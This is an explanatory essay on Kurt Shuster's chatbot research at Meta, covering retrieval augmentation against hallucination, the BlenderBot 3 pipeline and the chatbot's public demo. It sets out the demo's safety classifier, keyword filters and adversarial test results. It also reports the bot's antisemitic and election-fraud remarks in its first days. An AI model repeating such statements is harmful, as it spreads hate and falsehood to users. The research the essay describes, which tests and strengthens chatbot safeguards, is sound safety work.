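# Kurt Shuster's research on factual accuracy and safety in Meta's chatbots

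## Kurt Shuster's work at FAIR and the chatbots that came before BlenderBot 3

Kurt Shuster is a computer scientist who worked on conversational AI at Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the research lab of the company now called Meta. His subject is open-domain dialogue, meaning chatbots that can talk about any topic rather than perform a specific task such as booking flights. Two of his papers bear most directly on the accuracy and safety of these chatbots. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021), Shuster, Poff and colleagues found that a chatbot invents fewer facts if it looks up documents before replying. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Shuster, Xu and colleagues described a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States, partly so that researchers could use those conversations to improve it.

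### Career and authorship

Shuster earned a B.A. and a Master of Engineering in computer science at Cornell University. Underline, a site for recorded conference talks, lists him in its speaker profile *Kurt Shuster* as a research engineer at FAIR in one place and a researcher at Meta AI in another. In a separate first-person profile there, he wrote that his work generally revolves around "grounding on external information (knowledge, images, etc.) to improve engagingness". Grounding here means basing a reply on something outside the conversation, such as an encyclopedia article or a photograph. This is one of the few public statements about the work that are his alone, and the aim he gives is engagingness, not accuracy.

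No reliable public source establishes whether or when he left Meta, or what he has done since. His most recent paper in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, dates from 2024, but researchers often publish papers long after doing the work. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as *Kurt Shuster 0001* to distinguish him from another Kurt Shuster at the firm Charles River Analytics.

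Shuster did this research with others. His author page in the Anthology lists thirteen papers. He is first author of seven, and Jason Weston, a researcher at FAIR, is a co-author of all thirteen, usually listed last, where machine learning papers tend to put the senior researcher. The BlenderBot 3 report has eighteen authors. Shuster is listed first, but a footnote marks him, Jing Xu, Mojtaba Komeili and Da Ju as equal contributors, so the order is no evidence that he did more than the other three. The list also doesn't show who had which idea.

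### How researchers made a chatbot between 2018 and 2022

The core of these chatbots is a language model, a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its builders first pre-train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. FAIR's dialogue group relied heavily on Reddit discussions, which are closer to conversation than books or news articles.

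After a model has learned to continue Reddit threads, its builders fine-tune it to make it a better conversational partner, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a chatbot, these were mostly conversations between crowdworkers, whom the researchers paid online to talk to each other under written instructions. The model receives a conversation up to some point and is trained to predict the line that the human wrote next. Crowdworkers also did much of the evaluation, chatting with the models or comparing their replies and saying which was more engaging or more human. Researchers also computed automatic scores such as perplexity, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the words a human used.

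In the BlenderBot 3 report, Shuster and colleagues argued that crowdworkers talk largely about what researchers instruct them to, which is unlikely to match what the public wants from a chatbot, particularly as those wants change. Paying for large amounts of data is also expensive. They therefore released chatbots to the public, though they acknowledged that unpaid users may not bother to give useful feedback and that some will be hostile.

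Another weakness is that pre-training rewards probable text, and a false sentence can be very probable. A fluent statement by a language model that is false or mixes up facts is called a hallucination. Shuster and colleagues opened the 2021 paper with an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters. Their prompt set up a conversation with a helpful AI assistant and asked it about Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning researcher at New York University. GPT-3 described him as a former Go champion who had moved into machine learning at Google/DeepMind, held a string of conference posts, contributed to half a dozen well-known techniques, and won best-paper and best-reviewer awards. The researchers then asked Cho which statements were false and highlighted them in the figure.

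The invented biography is detailed, and the conferences and techniques it mentions exist, so a reader who did not know Cho would have little reason to doubt it. Shuster and colleagues observed that models often confuse two similar entities, or get everything right except for one token that makes the sentence false. They attributed these errors to the way language models store knowledge implicitly in their parameters rather than in an explicit list of facts. Even the largest models of the time hallucinated.

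### Personas, Wikipedia and the ranking of candidates

Much of the group's work ran on ParlAI, an open framework for training and evaluating models on many public dialogue datasets. Shuster pins ParlAI's code on his GitHub profile, along with Mephisto, a set of tools for running crowdsourcing tasks, and the code for *Talk The Walk*. He is second author of that paper, which is about navigating New York City through dialogue.

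In 2018 the group helped to run ConvAI2, a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and Shuster co-wrote the organisers' report. The task was persona-based chat, in which each speaker plays a character described in a few sentences. Shuster and colleagues later recalled that the top two teams both used pre-trained transformers (the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models) that were large for their day. This was early evidence for pre-training a model before fine-tuning it on dialogue. But a model needs little knowledge of the world to stay in character as, for example, a cat owner who likes hiking.

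*Wizard of Wikipedia* (2019) addressed that gap. Emily Dinan, Stephen Roller and Shuster were its joint first authors. The researchers paired up crowdworkers and gave one of them, the "wizard", passages from Wikipedia relevant to the conversation so far. The wizard could pick a sentence and write a reply based on it, while the other speaker, who saw no passages, asked about whatever was interesting. The researchers collected 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics this way. The dataset keeps the passage with the reply, so a model can learn from it both what to look up and how to turn an encyclopedia sentence into something a person might say. The group later used the dataset to measure how much of a model's reply came from the passage that a human had used at that point. In the 2021 paper, however, Shuster and colleagues put this work among the systems limited to fixed documents, small document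 sets or simple ways of matching text.

Better matching was the purpose of Poly-encoders (2020), by Samuel Humeau, Shuster and colleagues. The problem is to score a large number of candidates, whether possible replies or documents, against a conversation. There were two established ways to do it:

- A bi-encoder turns the conversation into one vector (a list of numbers) and each candidate into another, and takes their dot product as the score. The candidate vectors can be computed in advance and stored, so scoring a new conversation takes one pass through the network and then cheap arithmetic. But the conversation and the candidate never meet until that final dot product.
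- A cross-encoder feeds the conversation and a candidate through the network together, so that every word of one can affect the treatment of every word of the other. This gives the best results, but it needs a separate pass for every candidate, which is hopeless with millions of documents.

A Poly-encoder keeps the stored candidate vectors and makes the conversation side richer. It boils the conversation down to a fixed number *m* of vectors, *c*₁ to *c*ₘ, however long the conversation is. For a candidate with vector *d*, it computes a weight *w*ᵢ for each *c*ᵢ according to how well *c*ᵢ matches *d*, with the weights adding up to 1. The score is then

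(*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*c*ₘ) · *d*

so the summary of the conversation differs from candidate to candidate. Suppose two people have discussed a dog and then a trip to Lisbon. A passage about Lisbon can put most of the weight on the vectors that carry the trip, where a bi-encoder has to squeeze both topics into a single vector. The extra cost per candidate is a little arithmetic, with no further pass through the network.

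The same flexibility makes it hard to search millions of documents, because fast search software needs one fixed query vector and a Poly-encoder's summary changes with each document. In one of the solutions Shuster and colleagues tried in 2021, a bi-encoder fetched a shortlist and the Poly-encoder rescored it.

### Pictures, and many skills in one model

Shuster's other line of work at the time was conversation about images. For *Image-Chat* (2020), Shuster, Bordes and colleagues collected 202,000 dialogues about 202,000 images, with speakers playing roles assigned from a list of 215 moods and styles. People preferred the best model's reply to a human-written one 47.7% of the time, where 50% would mean parity. That is an impressive figure for 2020, but it measures how engaging the replies were, so a witty remark about a photograph could win even if it was incorrect. Much of the human evaluation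 in this literature has the same limitation.

By then the group had a collection of datasets that each taught one skill, and the question was whether a single model could learn them all. *The Dialogue Dodecathlon* (Shuster, Ju and colleagues, 2020) assembled twelve tasks, covering personality, empathy, asking questions, answering them from knowledge sources, and discussing images. A model trained on the tasks together beat a baseline that started from BERT, Google's general-purpose pre-trained model. The paper attributes most of that gain to the very large dialogue datasets used in training. In a companion effort, Smith, Williamson, Shuster and colleagues (2020) introduced *BlendedSkillTalk*, a dataset for studying how a model combines being engaging, knowledgeable and empathetic within one conversation. Here too, models trained on several skills did better than models trained on one.

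BlenderBot 1 combined these pieces at a larger scale. Stephen Roller was first author of the paper, *Recipes for Building an Open-Domain Chatbot*, and Shuster was one of a dozen authors. The team pre-trained models on Reddit discussions, fine-tuned them on the group's crowdworker datasets, and released three sizes, with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. Human judges rated the best of them more engaging and more human than earlier chatbots. The team also examined the model's failures, which included hallucination. BlenderBot 1 could draw only on its training data, so it could make up facts, and the facts it did have went out of date. The 2021 retrieval paper aimed to fix this problem.

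The group set out its long-term plans in a 2020 survey, *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, again with Roller as first author and Shuster as a co-author. They wanted agents that keep learning after release, have engaging things to say, and behave well, and they wanted the research to be open. Two years later, Shuster and colleagues cited the survey in the BlenderBot 3 report for the two ideas that shaped that project: that releasing models and data speeds up other people's research, and that conversations with the public are a better guide to what users want than datasets designed by researchers. Between the two papers, the group tested learning from a deployed system in LIGHT, a text-based role-playing game.

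Several papers then addressed particular defects in the BlenderBot line. In *Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue*, Shuster, Smith and colleagues (2021) combined BlenderBot's language component with a vision model. Their best system beat existing models at talking about images and matched the original BlenderBot in text conversation. They also added safety components and found that these did not make the system less appealing to people. This matters because companies have less reason to add safeguards that make a product less enjoyable, although the finding comes from paid evaluators rather than people using the chatbot for their own reasons.

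Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2022), in *Am I Me or You?*, studied a failure in which a chatbot loses track of who it is and takes on the role of the person it is talking to. They trained separate models to recognise who is speaking and used them to measure the problem automatically. They also tried changing the chatbot's architecture, its training and the way it picks its words. The best versions cut mistaken identity by nearly 65%, according to human annotators, and were also more engaging. The researchers still called the problem challenging.

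BlenderBot 2 added internet search and a long-term memory. Shuster was second author, after Mojtaba Komeili, of the paper behind the search component. He was first author of the paper on its successor, SeeKeR, which uses a single model to write the search query, extract the relevant knowledge and compose the reply.

### Large language models and group chat

Shuster also co-authored OPT, a family of general-purpose language models that Meta released in 2022 so that outside researchers could study systems of GPT-3's size. GPT-3 itself was then available mostly through a paid interface. Meta built the largest BlenderBot 3 on OPT-175B, the largest OPT model. In OPT-IML (2022), Srinivasan Iyer and colleagues fine-tuned OPT on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions. dblp lists Shuster seventh among the paper's eighteen authors. Weston is not listed, and the work was not specifically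 about chatbots.

*Multi-Party Chat* (2023) returned to dialogue. dblp lists Jimmy Wei as first author and Shuster as second. Nearly all the systems described above assume two speakers who take turns. In a group, a model also has to decide when to speak and keep several characters distinct. The researchers collected role-played group conversations in the LIGHT setting and found that models trained on them did better in groups than models trained only on two-person conversations.

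## Laboratory tests of retrieval as a remedy for invented facts

Retrieval augmentation means fetching documents relevant to a conversation and giving them to the model before it writes its reply. Researchers had already used it successfully to answer factual questions when Shuster and colleagues adapted it to dialogue in 2021. Dialogue is harder because the system has to search with a whole conversation instead of a single question. Often nobody has asked a question, so the system has to find a fact that helps continue the conversation.

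### How the system finds passages and writes from them

The retriever finds documents, and the generator writes the reply. The researchers split Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. For each conversation, their standard retriever, a bi-encoder, returned the best few passages, usually five, and gave each a probability based on its dot-product score. In most experiments, the generator was BART, a model with 400 million parameters.

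The designs differ in how they combine several passages. In RAG-Token (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation), which Patrick Lewis and colleagues had introduced for question answering, the generator computes the probability of each possible next word once per passage, and the system takes a weighted average:

*p*(word) = *r*₁*g*₁ + … + *r*ₖ*g*ₖ

Here *r*ⱼ is the probability that the retriever assigns to passage *j*, and *g*ⱼ is the probability that the generator assigns to the word based on the conversation, passage *j* and the reply so far. The probability of the whole reply is the product of these averages, one for each word.

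Suppose a user asks where and when a band formed, and the retriever returns passages about two bands with the same name. One band formed in Leeds in 1970, and its passage has a retrieval probability of 0.6. The other formed in Glasgow in 1990, and its passage has a probability of 0.4. (All these numbers are invented.) The generator gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.9 with the Leeds passage and 0.1 with the Glasgow one, so RAG-Token gives it 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. "Glasgow" gets the remaining 0.42. If the same numbers apply to the years, "Leeds, 1990" has a probability of 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.24, although neither band formed there that year.

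RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the entire reply with each passage separately, then takes the weighted average. "Leeds, 1990" now gets 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, because neither passage supports both the city and the year.

Both designs also train the retriever. The retrieval probabilities are part of the formula, so when the system gives a low probability to the words a human wrote, training can shift the conversation's vector towards more helpful passages. On familiar topics, the sentence the human had used appeared in the retriever's top five passages 13.8% of the time before this training and 36.8% of the time afterwards. When it did not appear, another passage may often have done just as well.

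Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), by Gautier Izacard and Edouard Grave, encodes each passage together with the conversation. The generator then draws on all the encoded passages at once. FiD does not use the retrieval probabilities, so training it does not change the retriever. Shuster and colleagues therefore trained a retriever in RAG and then used it in FiD, a combination they called FiD-RAG.

They also designed RAG-Turn, a variant for conversations that change subject. It retrieves passages separately for different turns, so that passages on one topic don't displace those on others. One version averages at every word, first over the passages for each turn and then over the turns. Another drafts a reply for each turn and rescores the drafts. Searching with only the latest message did worse on nearly every automatic measure.

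### Knowledge F1

Shuster and colleagues introduced Knowledge F1 to measure whether the generator used relevant passages. It measures the word overlap between a model's reply and the passage a human used when answering at the same point in the conversation, which Wizard of Wikipedia records for each reply. If *P* is the share of the reply's words that occur in the passage, and *R* is the share of the passage's words that occur in the reply, the score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), usually multiplied by 100. An eight-word reply that shares four words with a ten-word passage has *P* = 0.5 and *R* = 0.4, and scores 44.

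This score measures how much a reply's wording overlaps with the passage, not whether the reply is true. A reply that gives the wrong year of birth loses only one word of overlap. A true reply based on another passage can score close to zero, while a reply that repeats a mistake in the passage scores well. A higher score is not always better, since the humans' own replies scored 35.9 and copying the passage outright would score 100.

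Knowledge F1 was still useful for comparing systems. Across the nine that people also judged, its correlation with hallucination was −0.95. Its correlation with engagingness was −0.66, so the systems that stuck closest to the passage tended to be less engaging.

Adding RAG-Token to BART raised Knowledge F1 from 17.7 to 26.0 on familiar topics, while ordinary word overlap with the human reply barely moved, from 21.0 to 22.5. On a second dataset, of conversations about films, the gain was only from 6.6 to 8.2. Some changes that one might expect to help did the opposite:

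- FiD-RAG scored 27.7 with five passages, 21.2 with 25 and 15.9 with 100, which is below BART without any retrieval. RAG-Sequence, which treats each passage separately, stayed at about 28 even with 50.
- With BlenderBot 1 as the generator, the score fell from 23.9 at 90 million parameters to 20.2 at 3 billion. The researchers' hypothesis was that the larger model relied on its own fluency instead of the passages.
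- Choosing words more randomly, a common way to make text varied, cut one RAG system's score from 26.5 to 19.3.

### What human judges found

The main evidence comes from human judges, who evaluated 100 replies per system on Wikipedia topics absent from the training data. They marked whether each reply contained any false information, so a mostly correct reply with one wrong date counted as a hallucination. They separately marked whether each reply was engaging.

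| System | Passages | Hallucination | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no retrieval | 0 | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 81.9% |
| RAG-Token with Poly-encoder | 5 | 20.9% | 77.9% |
| RAG-Turn, averaged over turns | 5 | 15.6% | 73.0% |
| RAG-Turn, one draft per turn | 5 | 21.0% | 85.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 78.0% |
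| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% |

In one conversation about the footballer Thierry Henry, BART wrote that he was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. FiD-RAG gave the correct year, 1977, and called him the current manager of Monaco. He held that job when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made but not when they wrote the paper, and they did not count the claim as false.

The judges were researchers from the same laboratory. They also saw the retrieved document that best matched each reply, and since BART retrieves nothing, they could probably tell which replies were BART's. This may have affected the numbers somewhat, but it does not plausibly explain a fall of 60 percentage points.

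Shuster and colleagues concluded that greater factuality does not seem to reduce conversational ability. The consistency results support this, since six of the eight retrieval systems did better than BART at giving replies that made sense in context. But all eight were less engaging than BART, and the two with the fewest hallucinations scored 14 and 7.5 points lower. With about 100 replies per system, a gap of seven or eight points could easily be chance, but a gap of 14 is less likely to be.

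In *Reason first, then respond*, Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues (2021) later put the same questions to expert judges, again about 100 replies on unseen topics. The judges rated 52% of BART's replies engaging, compared with 66% for BART with RAG, reversing the earlier order. The hallucination figures, 64% and 16%, hardly changed. Retrieval itself therefore reduced hallucination in both tests but made replies less engaging only in the first. Keeping very close to the retrieved text, however, does seem to make replies duller.

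### Live search, and writing the knowledge first

Because a stored copy of Wikipedia goes out of date, Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021) replaced it with a search engine in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*. One model reads the conversation and writes a search query, the engine (Bing) returns pages, and a second model uses Fusion-in-Decoder to write a reply from them. For training, the researchers collected 9,633 conversations in which one crowdworker could search the web. In a sample of these conversations, Wikipedia accounted for under 9% of the searches, so earlier work had left out most of what people look up.

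Other crowdworkers then chatted with the system and marked about 750 replies from each version. They judged 5.3% factually incorrect with search and 7.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain in engagingness was much clearer, from 69.9% to 81.4%. These error rates are not comparable with BART's 68% in the laboratory evaluation, where judges had the relevant passage in front of them and examined replies on topics that called for facts. Crowdworkers in a casual chat see fewer factual claims and probably miss some of the false ones.

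Komeili and colleagues also published examples of the model's failures. It credited Bruno Mars with work on Cardi B's song "Bodak Yellow", apparently because the pages it retrieved mentioned his songs with her. When asked about a venue named Elsewhere, it left the name out of its search query. In other cases it found the right page but gave a generic reply. BlenderBot 2, which used this search method, also tended to mix up facts or fail to use what it had found.

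To reduce hallucination, Adolphs and colleagues built Knowledge to Response (K2R), a system that first writes out the knowledge it will use and then writes a reply based on that knowledge and the conversation. Hallucination fell from 16% with ordinary RAG to 7% with K2R, but engagingness also fell, from 66% to 53%.

The split also makes errors easier to trace, since a reader can see the intermediate sentence, but it doesn't check whether that sentence is true. When Adolphs and colleagues inserted a made-up claim that companies like Starbucks use huskies to deliver hot drinks in the Arctic, the model repeated it to its conversation partner. They therefore trained another version with a confidence setting from 0 to 10, deliberately giving it wrong knowledge part of the time. At 0 the model could disregard the sentence and at 10 it relied on it heavily, but someone still has to decide how much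 confidence the sentence deserves.

In a separate test on real Google queries, a RAG model trained for dialogue included the right answer in 13.8% of its replies, although its Wikipedia index contained the relevant information. When a question-answering model supplied the knowledge, K2R included the right answer in 39% of its replies. This rose to 46.3% when the researchers favoured drafts that contained the supplied answer.

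Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, added live search to this two-step method in SeeKeR, where one model writes the search query, the knowledge and the reply in turn. Crowdworkers judged 46.5% of SeeKeR's turns knowledgeable, compared with 27.9% for BlenderBot 2, and marked a similar share of each system's turns factually incorrect (3.9% for SeeKeR and 4.2% for BlenderBot 2). SeeKeR therefore offered much more information without a noticeable rise in errors.

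A harder test used 100 topics from the news of January 2022. The researchers asked models to continue a sentence about recent developments, and judges checked the results online. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of SeeKeR built on GPT-2 included something false in 58% of its continuations, compared with 73% for GPT-2 of the same size and 62% for a GPT-3 model. Adding "January 2022" to the search query lowered SeeKeR's rate to 51%, and a version trained on both dialogue and ordinary text had a rate of 42%. GPT-3 included something true more often than the GPT-2-based SeeKeR (58% against 43%), but it rarely mentioned anything recent.

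These models are tiny by the standards of 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. The causes of their errors are less obviously tied to size. SeeKeR credited the critic Terry Teachout with Michelle Alexander's book *The New Jim Crow* because a retrieved page mentioned both authors. In another conversation, it gave a birth year for the director Wong Kar-wai that matched the film site IMDb but not Wikipedia. A better model would probably avoid the first mistake, but the second came from the source.

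### BlenderBot 3

BlenderBot 3 extended SeeKeR's sequence with decisions about whether to search and whether to consult a long-term memory. Suppose a user who earlier mentioned teaching physics asks whether the Webb telescope has found anything new:

1. The model reads the latest message and outputs a decision to search. It makes a similar decision about its stored notes on the conversation.
2. It writes a query, such as "Webb telescope discoveries".
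3. A search engine, Mojeek, returns documents. This is the only step that the language model does not carry out.
4. The model copies out a relevant piece of text. Shuster and colleagues trained this step only on text taken directly from the documents, to discourage invention.
5. It selects the note that the user teaches physics.
6. It writes a reply from the conversation, the copied text and the note.

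If the model uses neither search nor memory, it picks something already mentioned in the conversation and bases the reply on that. A further step summarises anything worth keeping from what the user has just said and adds it to the notes. Special codes in the input determine which step the model performs.

In short conversations with crowdworkers, the largest BlenderBot 3 made factually incorrect statements in 2.1% of turns, compared with 5.1% for BlenderBot 1. BlenderBot 1 also had far fewer chances to be wrong, because crowdworkers judged only 14.7% of its turns knowledgeable, compared with 46.4% for BlenderBot 3. BlenderBot 1 therefore had roughly one incorrect turn for every three knowledgeable ones, while BlenderBot 3 had one for every 22. Crowdworkers found more of BlenderBot 1's turns engaging, however (93.9% compared with 88.1%).

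The largest BlenderBot 3 differed in size as well as retrieval, with 175 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter version was incorrect in 3.3% of turns, which was not a statistically significant improvement on BlenderBot 1. The crowdworkers' standards also seem to shift between studies, so only comparisons within a study are very informative. In the SeeKeR paper, which used the same procedure, BlenderBot 1 was incorrect in 9.1% of turns and knowledgeable in 36.2%.

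Shuster and colleagues also compared BlenderBot 3 with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model without search, on 300 questions about topics in the news in July 2022. Leaving out ties, judges found BlenderBot 3's answer more current in 82% of pairs and more specific in 76%, but more truthful in only 51%. InstructGPT often replied that it hadn't heard any news on the topic, which is uninformative but not false. BlenderBot 3 tended to copy from its search results, including outdated or incorrect ones. BlenderBot 3 roughly matched InstructGPT on truthfulness despite taking more risks, and a user who wants news might reasonably prefer it.

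### Mistaken identity

Some false statements are not caused by missing documents. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster and colleagues counted how often a chatbot takes on its partner's identity. In one example from the fantasy game LIGHT, a model playing a guest meets a thief and says, "I am your thief!", even though the model's input included its own role.

Human annotators found this error in 6.45% of the lines written by a version of BlenderBot 1 trained on the game, and in 35.1% of its conversations. Human players made it in 1.34% of their lines. The model's rate did not fall when the researchers let it read the last 1,024 tokens instead of the standard 128, enough for the whole conversation and the character descriptions. The rate was then 7.35%, so forgetting does not seem to explain the error.

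Their automatic measure, role-playing accuracy, is the share of a model's lines that a trained classifier assigns to the right character. They tried several remedies:

- Generating several replies and keeping the one that the classifier rated most in character reduced mistaken identity to 5.56% of lines. Applying the classifier to partly written replies as well reduced it to 4.27%.
- Training the model to avoid words that the classifier associated with the wrong character did not help. One version raised the rate to 10.51%.
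- Changing the network so that it consulted the character description again while writing each word kept the role in view throughout the reply.

The results show that a model can score misleadingly well when the same tool is used to improve it and to grade it. When the classifier guided the model's replies as they were being written, the model's role-playing accuracy was 92.8%, about the same as the human players' 92.7%. But annotators found about three times as many identity mistakes in the model's lines as in the human players' lines.

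## What happened when the public talked to BlenderBot 3

Most of the evidence on BlenderBot 3 described so far came from paid crowdworkers. Shuster and colleagues also wanted evidence from the public, because crowdworkers are expensive and don't ask what real users ask. They wanted to release the public's conversations so that any laboratory could study how to make a chatbot more useful and less offensive. Google had published papers on its chatbots Meena and LaMDA without releasing the models or the data, so other researchers could not easily build on that work.

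*The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues, 2023), which Shuster co-wrote, adds another reason. Small controlled evaluations had proved unreliable, and a large group of public users can find safety failures and ways around the safeguards that laboratory tests would miss.

### An earlier trial in a fantasy game

The group had already tried this on a smaller scale. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) put chatbots into LIGHT, a free fantasy game. The game paired a human player with a model and gave each a character and a location, and they sent six messages each. Another model awarded the player stars for acting the part well, and the stars counted towards a leaderboard. The player could then start another dialogue or leave. The researchers compared models by their continue rate, the share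 of players who carried on.

The researchers treated the players' messages as examples of good replies and retrained the models on them. By the time they froze the data, 13,188 players had written about 231,000 messages in 41,131 dialogues. The earlier LIGHT dataset had 111,000 messages from 1,052 crowdworkers. The researchers paid for advertisements instead of paying the players, and each message cost about a fifth as much as a crowdsourced one.

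To compare the quality of the data, the researchers tested models on picking a player's actual next line from 20 candidates. A model trained on all the crowdsourced data was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 83.6% for one trained on the same amount of game data and 86.0% for one trained on all the game data. Reaching 80.6% with game data cost less than an eighth as much as with crowdsourced data, not counting the work of building a game that people want to play.

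The test favours the game data, since it uses conversations from the same game. On conversations between crowdworkers, two rounds of retraining raised accuracy only from 87.1% to 87.7%. But the argument for deployment is largely that players and crowdworkers talk about different things. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as crowdworkers and "smiles" 12.9 times as often, while crowdworkers talked more about farms and harvests. Training on game data had a modest effect on players, raising the continue rate by 1.3 percentage points, give or take 0.7.

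To the researchers' surprise, the larger model's continue rate in the trial was 3.2 points lower than the smaller model's, even though it contradicted itself less and confused its identity less often. Crowdworkers asked to examine the two models marked 5.3% of the larger one's messages as repetitive or boring, compared with 2.1% of the smaller one's. They gave the two models almost identical overall ratings, so a paid evaluation alone could easily have missed the problem.

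LIGHT was a much safer place to experiment than an open chat page. The deployed models could only choose from existing lines, which the researchers had screened for offensive language. Players were also in character, so a thief's threat to steal money was not very shocking. BlenderBot 3 wrote its own replies about the real world. Its users often treated it as an assistant, so their messages were not good examples of what it should say, and the researchers needed explicit feedback instead.

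### The demo and its safeguards

Meta opened the demo to adults in the United States on Friday, 5 August 2022. Users first had to tick a box to acknowledge that the bot was "likely to make untrue or offensive statements", promise to report such statements, and agree not to provoke them on purpose. Bloomberg's *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) includes the box's wording. The terms let Meta release selected conversations for research after removing identifying details, but users could untick another box to keep a conversation out of the research data.

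Each of the bot's messages had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. Anyone who clicked thumbs-down could choose a reason: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or other. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it should have done better. Users could also click on a message to see the search query and source behind it, or open a page listing what the bot had stored in its memory.

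Shuster and colleagues placed several safeguards around the model:

1. A safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages safe or unsafe, checked the user's message. So did a list of keywords. If either flagged it, the bot changed the subject.
2. Checks for certain topics, including self-harm and medical issues such as Covid, triggered replies that the researchers had written in advance.
3. Otherwise the model wrote a reply, and the classifier and the keyword list checked that too. If either flagged it, the user saw a change of subject instead.
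4. If an offensive reply still got through, the user could report it with the thumbs-down menu.

The researchers also trained the model itself to respond gracefully when someone told it that it had said something offensive.

The researchers acknowledged that changing the subject has a drawback. A user who asks a serious question about religion and gets a question about hobbies will probably find the bot evasive or dull. When Meta announced the work by Shuster and colleagues, it said it would accept less engaging conversation in the short term for the sake of long-term safety. The group's earlier image chatbot had stayed as appealing after they added safety components, but the paid evaluators who judged it had less reason than the public to raise sensitive subjects.

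### Safety tests before the launch

Before adding these safeguards, Shuster and colleagues ran the raw models through Safety Bench, a set of automatic tests. They sent each model four kinds of messages and counted the replies that at least one of three tools flagged as unsafe. The tools were a classifier, a keyword matcher and Perspective API, an outside service that scores text for toxicity.

| Model | Safe messages | Real-world noise | Unsafe, not adversarial | Unsafe and adversarial |
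|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 2.8% | 15.6% | 26.1% | 16.1% |
| BlenderBot 3, 3 billion parameters | 5.0% | 13.3% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| BlenderBot 3, 175 billion parameters | 1.1% | 4.4% | 21.7% | 27.8% |

The largest BlenderBot 3 had the lowest rate in three of the four settings, and the researchers concluded that it was largely safer than the original BlenderBot. The exception, the adversarial setting, is important because people who set out to provoke a chatbot send adversarial messages. In a second test, using hateful messages, a classifier flagged 42.6% of BlenderBot 3's replies as offensive, compared with 6.5% of BlenderBot 1's. These rates don't predict what users of the demo would see, since the safeguards would catch many of the bad replies, but they do show that the safeguards had a lot to catch.

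The researchers then used a few advertisements to bring people to the website. Users flagged about 15 of the largest model's 9,197 messages (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate.

They were more cautious with the model's weights, the parameters needed to run a copy. They released the 3-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions openly, but researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories had to request access to the 175-billion-parameter version. They argued that larger models have more potential for misuse. Releasing weights saves others the money and energy needed to train the model again, but it also lets people remove the safeguards, which visitors to the demo cannot do. It was therefore reasonable to let the public chat with a model that they could not download.

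### The first few days

Within two days, on Sunday, 7 August, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Jeff Horwitz posted screenshots of conversations with the bot. Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that the bot said in these conversations that Donald Trump was still president and that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". Bloomberg reported that the bot had also called it "not implausible" that Jewish people controlled the economy. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 278* records the antisemitic remarks under the same date.

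Other journalists asked about Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The bot called him "too creepy and manipulative" in a conversation with Insider, and in a reply quoted in The Conversation it accused his company of exploiting people for money. In *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, Meyer (2022) collected replies about him that ranged from "a good businessman" to "a bad person". In other conversations the bot approved of Joe Biden, supported Bernie Sanders, or claimed to be a Christian and a plumber. These were clearly not stable opinions, but some users still received antisemitic replies.

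Joelle Pineau, who ran fundamental AI research at Meta, replied on 8 August in a note added to the company's announcement of the work by Shuster and colleagues. She called the offensive responses "painful" to see but argued that public demos were needed to build robust chatbots. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. Based on feedback from 25% of participants on 260,000 bot messages, users had flagged 0.11% of responses as inappropriate (roughly 290 messages), 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off topic. Some outlets misreported these figures. Government Technology's *How long did it take for Meta’s new chatbot to start spewing*, for example, referred to 260,000 conversations instead of 260,000 messages.

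### The case against the launch

The most serious criticism is that Meta knew this would happen. Meta had predicted offensive statements in its consent box, its tests had shown that the raw model did badly with hostile messages, and Shuster and colleagues had cited Microsoft's Tay as an example of what hostile users can do. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it offline within 48 hours after it praised Hitler, but Meta left BlenderBot 3 running. On 9 August, the day after Pineau's statement, the blogger John Gruber asked it who had won the 2020 election and reported that it answered Trump, "but only because of voter fraud" (Gruber, 2022). He was baffled that Meta had not taken it down.

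Rabbi Abraham Cooper of the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation, made a similar point in *Meta's Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Spews 'Unacceptable' Antisemitic Conspiracy Theory* (Ghermezian, 2022). He called it unacceptable that Meta had not taken steps from the beginning to keep haters off its new technology. Meta had taken some steps, so it would be fairer to say that they were inadequate. The same applies to the criticism from Will McKeon-White, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who told TechTarget that Meta should have used terms of use or filters, since the demo had both.

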